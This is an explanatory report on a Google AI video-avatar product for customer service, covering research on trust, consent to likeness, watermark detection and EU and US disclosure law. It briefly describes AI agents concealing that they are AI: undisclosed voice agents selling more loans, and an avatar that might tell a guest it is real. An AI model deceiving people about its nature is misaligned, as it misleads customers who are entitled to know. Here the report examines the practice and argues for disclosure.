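Seymour, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Crossed the Uncanny Valley?*, also found that people who observed an interview trusted and preferred a human-realistic avatar, with medium to large effects. Neuroscience News' *Realistic AI Avatars Boost Trust in Science Communication* reports that people in a study by Jasmin Baake and colleagues found realistic avatars more trustworthy than stylised ones, although the researchers had suspected that small glitches and faulty lip-sync might trigger the uncanny valley.

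Small visual flaws may even help. *Even better than the real thing*, from the research-software company iMotions, describes an experiment in which subtle visual flaws in a video of a person increased viewers' trust in that person and their willingness to pay, though viewers rarely noticed the flaws consciously. The result is surprising and comes from a company that sells tools for this kind of research, so it should be replicated before anyone designs an avatar around it.

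In most of these experiments, people only watched the avatar, so they never had to wait for it to answer or stop it from talking over them. When people did hold a conversation, many of their complaints were about timing. Participants in the UK survey described awkwardly long pauses, and one said the avatar sometimes cut them off mid-sentence.

Two experiments in *Less Artificial, More Intelligent* help to separate the effect of timing from that of appearance. The researchers told participants that an AI controlled the digital human, but a person secretly did, so it could converse as well as a human. Participants still preferred a real person on a video call, but the researchers found no evidence of a remaining difference once they accounted for picture quality.

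So people care about appearance, but a good conversation seems to remove most of the other problems. A two-second pause probably hurts Live Avatar more than slightly odd skin. A company could test this by giving some customers the avatar with no added delay and others the same avatar with one or two extra seconds before each reply.

### Angry customers and small talk

Unlike people taking surveys or watching dental videos, many customers are already angry when they call customer service. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) studied how angry customers respond to chatbots with human features, such as a name and a picture. They analysed more than 1.5 million text entries from an international telecoms company's chatbot, then ran four experiments.

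Customers who weren't angry slightly preferred the humanlike chatbots. Angry customers were less satisfied with them and also thought less of the company. The researchers argue that this is because a humanlike agent raises expectations. When it falls short, an angry customer is more likely to hold it responsible and want to punish someone.

A moving face could raise customers' expectations much further than a name and a small picture. If it does, the effect on angry customers could be worse with Live Avatar than Crolic and colleagues found with typed chat. It could also be better, since some people find it harder to be rude to a face. The experiments by Crolic and colleagues don't show which is more likely, because none of the chatbots talked.

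An airline could still use the finding. Passengers who call just after a cancellation are likely to be angry, so it could send them to a person or a voice-only agent and keep the avatar for routine changes. It should make that choice before the call starts.

*Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) suggests that companies shouldn't make an agent chat more just because it has a friendly face. Participants imagined asking an AI representative for help, such as with an online order. They were less satisfied when it made small talk about the flu season before getting to the order. The researchers attribute this to awkwardness, because people didn't expect a machine to chat about the flu. Real customers may react differently from people who only imagine a conversation, but cutting the small talk would also lower the video bill.

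### When trust does harm

Trusting an agent more helps customers only when the agent is right. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 70 percent are correct, and customers act on 60 percent of them. If a face raises the share they act on to 80 percent, customers act on 140 more correct answers and 60 more wrong ones. The face then does more good than harm only if the average harm from acting on a wrong answer is less than about 2.3 times the average benefit of acting on a correct one.

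The general rule is:

break-even cost of a wrong answer = value of a correct answer × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

At 95 percent accuracy, the extra trust does more harm than good only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Answers about breakfast hours fall well below that threshold, but advice about whether a passenger needs a visa may exceed it, because a wrong answer can ruin a holiday and a correct one saves a few minutes of searching.

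These sums assume that a face makes people trust right and wrong answers equally. That seems likely, since the face doesn't show which answers are right. Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Celebrity-as-a-Service* that using avatars of famous people in customer service doesn't make the underlying AI more capable.

An agent's face can also affect how people judge the product it is selling. *Actors, Agents, and Avatars* (2024) describes a live-stream shopping study in which realistic digital humans improved viewers' opinions of a product's quality.

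Google has known about this risk since at least 2021, when more than 20 DeepMind researchers warned that people credit humanlike AI with empathy and consistent reasoning, and so trust it too much. InternetUA noted the warning in its report on the launch. The warning applies to voices too, and the experiments don't clearly show that adding a face makes the problem worse. Most of the experiments that found higher trust compared a realistic face with a less realistic one. The peer-support study compared a face with a voice alone, and people trusted the voice slightly more.

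Companies can reduce the risk by giving customers something other than the face to rely on. When the agent changes a flight, for example, the app could show the new date and price directly from the airline's booking system and ask the passenger to confirm them. Even a passenger who trusts the avatar completely could then notice a wrong date.

### Customers who need or prefer something else

A face could in principle help people who lip-read. Many people with hearing loss combine what they hear with what they see, which they can't do on a phone call. Google doesn't appear to have published any test of whether people can lip-read Live Avatar, and such tests seem rare for generated faces in general.

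An avatar with the wrong mouth shapes could make speech harder to understand than the voice alone, especially for people who rely on lip-reading. In the McGurk effect, many people who hear "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" perceive "da". The simplest way to test whether the face helps is to have people with hearing loss write down sentences heard in background noise, first with the voice alone and then with the avatar, and compare how many words they get right.

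Captions are a safer choice than a face. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), 156 people watched a video of a patient questioning a medical avatar. The written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to their trust, and the avatar's hospital uniform least. The researchers suggest some of the speech may have been hard to hear. Developers can already request transcripts from Gemini, so captions would cost far less than the face.

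Deaf customers who can't follow speech at all also need a way to type, as do some other customers. In the UK survey, one person preferred text because speaking made them anxious, and another liked reading at their own pace. People on a crowded train may not want to discuss a bank account aloud, and blind customers gain nothing from the video.

Companies should therefore ask customers, before the conversation starts, whether they want video. If the app only hides the picture, the company would probably still pay for the video, because Google would keep generating it. Starting a voice-only session would avoid that charge.

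## What protects people from impersonation and deception?

Google gives custom avatars only to customers it has approved, which can stop a company from copying someone's face without permission. Since August 2026, EU law has also required that people know when they are talking to an AI. This can stop a hotel guest from mistaking an avatar for a human receptionist. Even if a receptionist agreed to lend their face to the avatar, guests might still believe they were talking to that receptionist.

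### Permission to use a face

Google Cloud suggests that companies use Live Avatar to create "branded corporate ambassadors" for their websites and apps, made from "authorized employee likenesses or paid talent with executed corporate releases". A release is a signed document that lets a company use a person's likeness. This is the clearest public sign of what Google expects, but it comes from a list of example uses, not a contract.

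Permission matters more for Live Avatar than for many similar products because a custom avatar needs only one picture, which anyone could take from a staff page or a social network. Google is stricter with its consumer avatars, which require users to be at least 18 and to record their own face and voice, according to *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*. Recording someone this way without their knowledge would be hard, so the recording is also a rough check of consent.

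The main check on business customers seems to be the allowlist. Google doesn't appear to have published its approval criteria, or said whether it approves each face or only the company. If it approves only the company, a hotel chain on the list could upload a picture of someone who never agreed. Google could prevent this by asking for the signed release or a short video of the person confirming their consent. The allowlist also doesn't stop people from making fakes with another company's software.

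Google's rules also forbid some kinds of impersonation. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a separate video model, applies the company's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and rules out "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities". The policy almost certainly covers Live Avatar too. It bans impersonating a person, living or dead, to deceive others without explicit disclosure. A company that copied someone's face but labelled the avatar as AI might not break that rule. But the policy also bans using people's biometric data without legally required consent, and in many US states the person could sue over the commercial use of their likeness.

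A signed release doesn't always give a company the right to use someone's likeness. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a contract can't let a company replace a person's work with a digital replica if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had no lawyer or union to represent them. A hotel receptionist who signed a one-line form might therefore be able to stop the hotel from using their avatar. In the EU, data-protection regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to most requests from an employer, and anyone who does agree can later withdraw their consent. A hotel would probably face less legal risk if it used a paid actor.

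Google doesn't appear to have said what should happen when an employee leaves. The hotel can easily retire the employee's face by changing the reference image, but whether it has to depends on the release and local law. A good release would give an end date and list the tasks the avatar may perform. It would also cover the employee's voice, which the hotel can copy separately from a short recording. And it would list the languages the avatar may speak, because an employee who speaks only English can't check what the avatar tells guests in Japanese.

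### Do Google's safety tests cover the face?

It isn't clear whether Google has published any safety tests of the avatar's video. The most likely place for them is the Gemini 3.8 Audio model card. Google DeepMind lists four models under that card, all of which produce sound: Gemini 3.8 Live, Extended Thinking and two text-to-speech models. It lists no separate card for Live Avatar, although Google's Omni video models have their own.

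Model cards for Google's other audio models give little reason to expect detailed tests of faces. In the March card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it worked with internal safety teams, but refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's limitations and acceptable uses. In its August card for translation and transcription models, Google DeepMind (2026) also refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro for acceptable uses. Gemini 3 Pro writes text, so tests of it can't show what happens when someone asks for an avatar of a politician or a child.

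A useful test of Live Avatar would try to create faces that Google means to forbid and report how often the system refuses. It would also check whether a harmless reference image can lead to a harmful video, such as one where the avatar smiles while telling someone that a relative's flight has crashed. Speech tests would miss that problem because the words and the voice could both be fine.

### What a watermark can show

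Google almost certainly adds its SynthID watermark to Live Avatar's output, as it did to the speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes to the picture and a second learns to detect them. During training, developers compress, crop and resize the images before passing them to the second network, so the first learns to make changes that survive ordinary editing. For sound, Google converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, adds the watermark to that picture and converts the result back into audio.

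A simpler watermark helps to explain how software can find a change that nobody can see. Suppose a secret pattern makes half the pixels in a picture slightly brighter and the other half slightly darker, each by half a level on a scale of 256. A detector that knows the pattern adds up the brightness of the first half and subtracts the second:

strength of the signal = change per pixel × √(number of pixels) ÷ normal variation between pixels

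For a frame of 720 by 400 pixels with a normal variation of 20 levels, the score is 0.5 × 537 ÷ 20, or about 13. An unmarked frame would almost never score that high by chance.

Compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, which can include part of a watermark. If it removed three-quarters of the watermark in this example, the strength would fall to about 3.4. About one in 2,500 unmarked frames would reach that level, or about three in a five-minute video, so a detector should combine evidence from many frames. Developers can choose the bitrate of Live Avatar's video, and a lower bitrate means more compression. Google doesn't appear to have published how often SynthID survives at each setting, or after someone records a call and posts the clip on social media, which usually compresses it again. Deliberate editing can weaken watermarks further.

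People can check a clip for SynthID in the Gemini app, which added video detection in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *YouTube brings Gemini Omni and personal avatars to Shorts at Google I/O*. A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. The table uses made-up numbers to show what might happen with 1,000 suspicious clips if the detector found 90 percent of Google's watermarks and wrongly flagged one unmarked clip in 1,000.

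| Source of the clip | Clips | Watermark found | No watermark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Another company's AI | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| A camera | 500 | 1 | 499 |

Of the 91 clips with a detected watermark, 90 came from AI. But 410 of the 909 clips with no detected watermark also came from AI, so a negative result is very weak evidence that a video is real. A clip that combines a HeyGen face with a Gemini voice could give a mixed result, with a Google watermark in the audio but none in the picture.

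Even a correct positive result doesn't show whether the person depicted consented. A hotel's authorised avatar and a scammer's copy of a real employee would both test positive if Google's software had made them. A well-known brand ambassador may help scammers, because customers learn to trust a face that scammers can imitate. Customers are safer starting the call from the hotel's own app than trying to tell from a face whether an avatar is authorised.

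A guest also can't use SynthID to recognize an AI avatar during a call, because people can't see or hear the watermark. The guest would have to record the conversation and upload it to check, and by then they might already have given the avatar their card number. PPC Land reports that videos made with YouTube's avatar feature carry "visible watermarks and digital labels like SynthID and C2PA". C2PA is a standard for attaching a record of a file's origin. A small, visible "AI" label in the corner of the hotel's video window would help the guest more than either hidden mark.

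### What a hotel has to tell its guests

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, has four rules that could apply to the check-in agent McNeal described. A provider is the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer is a company that uses it.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it means for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| People must know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | The app should tell guests when the conversation starts |
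| Generated sound, pictures, video and text must carry a machine-readable mark | Provider | Google's watermark may be enough for the sound and video |
| People must know when a system is recognising their emotions | Deployer | This may apply because Gemini responds to tone |
| Companies must disclose deepfakes | Deployer | This probably applies if the avatar looks like a real receptionist |

If the hotel builds an agent and offers it under its own brand, it may count as the agent's provider, so the provider's duties may not fall only on Google.

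Relying on the exception for obvious cases would also be risky. In Nightingale and Farid (2022), *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, people asked to tell photographs of real faces from generated ones were right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A moving face gives more clues than a photograph, and several reporters found Google's demonstration creepy, but they already knew it was an avatar.

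The Act requires clear information by the first interaction. An avatar could start with "I'm the hotel's AI assistant". If that takes two seconds, it would add about $124 to the video bill for 10,000 calls. A guest might talk over it, however, so a written label that stays on the screen is safer and costs almost nothing. The information must also be accessible, so a blind guest needs to hear it. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

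In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to amend the Act in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The deal gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but only for systems on the market before 2 August. Live Avatar launched in September, so it probably didn't qualify for the extra time. The deal didn't delay the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

In the United States, the rules depend on the state. Suppose the hotel calls its avatar Emma, gives it a realistic face and never mentions AI:

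- In Maine, the hotel would probably break a 2025 law that requires clear notice whenever a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The hotel's intentions don't matter.
- In Utah, most businesses have to disclose the AI only when a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a person. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, have to do so from the start in some high-risk conversations.
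- In California, a law from 2019 bans bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A routine check-in might not count, but an offer of a more expensive room could.

A hotel chain could satisfy all three by following the EU rule everywhere. It should still test, in every language it offers, how the avatar answers a guest who asks "Are you real?", because a label wouldn't make up for the avatar saying "yes".

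### Tone of voice and the camera

The hotel may also have to tell guests about emotion recognition, but this is less clear. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice. Google Cloud's *Gemini の機能を構成する*, a Japanese guide to setting up the model, describes tone adaptation as an attempt to understand and respond to a user's tone and emotional expression, which sounds close to the Act's definition.

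Google could argue that the agent's purpose is to check guests in. The Act's introduction also says that detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, doesn't meet the definition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The definition probably wouldn't cover an agent that speaks more quietly because the guest is whispering, but it might cover one that apologises because the guest sounds angry. A native audio model leaves no written record of whether it inferred an emotion.

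The hotel may not be able to turn off tone adaptation. According to the same guide, developers need the setting for it only with an older Gemini 2.5 model, and the setting doesn't apply to Gemini 3.8 Live. Google Cloud still lists the feature for Gemini 3.8 Live, so it is probably always on. The simplest precaution is to tell guests before the call that the assistant may respond to their tone of voice.

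If regulators treated the agent as an emotion recognition system, it would also count as high-risk and have to meet requirements for documentation, testing and human oversight. The May deal postponed those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The law is much stricter at work and in education. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidance, the ban covers a call centre that tracks its employees' emotions, but not one that tracks its customers'. The hotel could therefore use the avatar with guests, but might break the law if it used the same one to train new receptionists. Google Cloud also suggests AI mentors for learners, but a school in the EU would need legal advice before using one that responds to students' emotions.

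When a guest holds up a booking confirmation to the camera, the video may also show their face and other people in the lobby. Under EU law, an ordinary picture of a face is personal data, but the stricter rules for biometric data apply only if software processes it to identify someone. Those rules would apply if the hotel used software to compare the guest's face with their passport photo, and the hotel would then usually need explicit consent.

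Illinois makes a similar distinction. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release before collecting a scan of face geometry or a voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A hotel that matched 2,000 guests' faces to their passports without a release could owe $2 million for negligence alone. Reading a booking number from an image carries far less risk, and the hotel can reduce that risk further by turning the camera on only when the guest needs to show something.

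Microphones can also pick up other people. Google Cloud charges for incoming sound while the model listens, whether or not it answers, so a silent model may still be processing a conversation at the next desk.

### How disclosure changes behaviour

Companies have a financial reason to resist disclosing that an agent is an AI. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied a Chinese financial company's calls offering loans to more than 6,200 customers. They randomly assigned each customer to a human or an AI voice agent and varied whether and when the AI disclosed what it was. Without disclosure, the AI sold as many loans as skilled employees and four times as many as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start of the call, its sales fell by almost 80 percent, which would put it slightly below the inexperienced employees.

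Customers who knew they were talking to an AI gave shorter answers and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script. Disclosure did less damage when it came later in the call, but the EU rule doesn't allow companies to delay it.

This result could mean that disclosure harms customers by putting them off a competent agent. It could instead mean that many customers care whether they are dealing with a person or an AI, so hiding the AI gets a "yes" from people who would otherwise have refused. The second explanation is more convincing for a loan, which costs the customer money and may not be in their interest, while the first is more convincing for a hotel check-in, where the guest already knows what they want.

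The effect would probably be smaller for Live Avatar's main use. The loan company called people who hadn't asked to hear from it and who lost nothing by hanging up, whereas a guest who needs a room key has a reason to keep talking. People are also far more used to talking to AI than they were in 2019, and Luo and colleagues found that disclosure did less harm among customers with experience of AI.

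Disclosure may even help a company keep customers when an agent fails. *Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2022) found that when a chatbot couldn't solve a problem, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more likely to stay with the company, perhaps because they expected less of it. This matters for voice agents, which still fail many customer-service tasks. But when the service was very important to customers, disclosure reduced their trust and, as a result, their willingness to stay.

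In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that people felt more heard after reading AI-written replies than human-written ones, but less heard if they believed a reply came from an AI. An avatar's sympathetic expression could also have less effect on people who know it is AI-generated. That would weaken the case for paying for a face, because a company in the EU can't legally benefit from guests thinking the avatar is human.

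Hiding the use of AI has its own risks. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who used AI in their work. People who disclosed this were trusted less, and those exposed by someone else were trusted even less. A hotel isn't an individual employee, but guests could easily react the same way if they learned from a news story that Emma wasn't a real person.

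These experiments used voice, text or written scenarios, so they can't show how disclosure works with a realistic moving face. A hotel could test this by randomly showing some guests the label "AI assistant" and others the same label plus "You can ask for a member of staff at any time", then measuring how many in each group finish checking in. Both groups would be told that the assistant is an AI, so the hotel wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

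### Changes to Google's suggested uses

Disclosure does little for a customer who knows that an avatar is an AI and follows its bad advice anyway. The harm then depends on what the company uses it for, and Google has changed its suggestions in two sensitive fields. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API の概要*, the Japanese version of its overview, still showed the older suggestions on 11 September, about two weeks before the launch. The English version had different ones by 10 November:

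| Field | Earlier suggestion | Current suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Companions that support and educate patients | Guides to facilities and the logistics of care |
| Finance | Advisers on wealth management and investment | Agents that sort everyday banking requests |
| Education | Mentors and companions for learners | The same |
| Company representatives | None | Avatars of consenting employees or paid actors |

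Google doesn't appear to have explained the changes. It may have made them before September, since its translations can lag behind the English text.

The newer suggestions would generally do less damage if the agent were wrong. An avatar that sends a patient to the wrong floor costs them ten minutes, while one that gives bad advice about a medicine could put them in hospital. Banking is less clear-cut. Sending a question about opening hours to the wrong department causes little trouble, but treating a report of a stolen card as routine could give a thief time to empty the account.

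The suggestions aren't restrictions, so a bank could still try to build an investment adviser with Live Avatar. The bank would have to follow Google's terms and the same financial rules that apply to any other adviser. It would also have to consider how customers might interpret the avatar's face. They may know from an "AI" label that the adviser isn't human but still assume that a confident figure in a suit is qualified.
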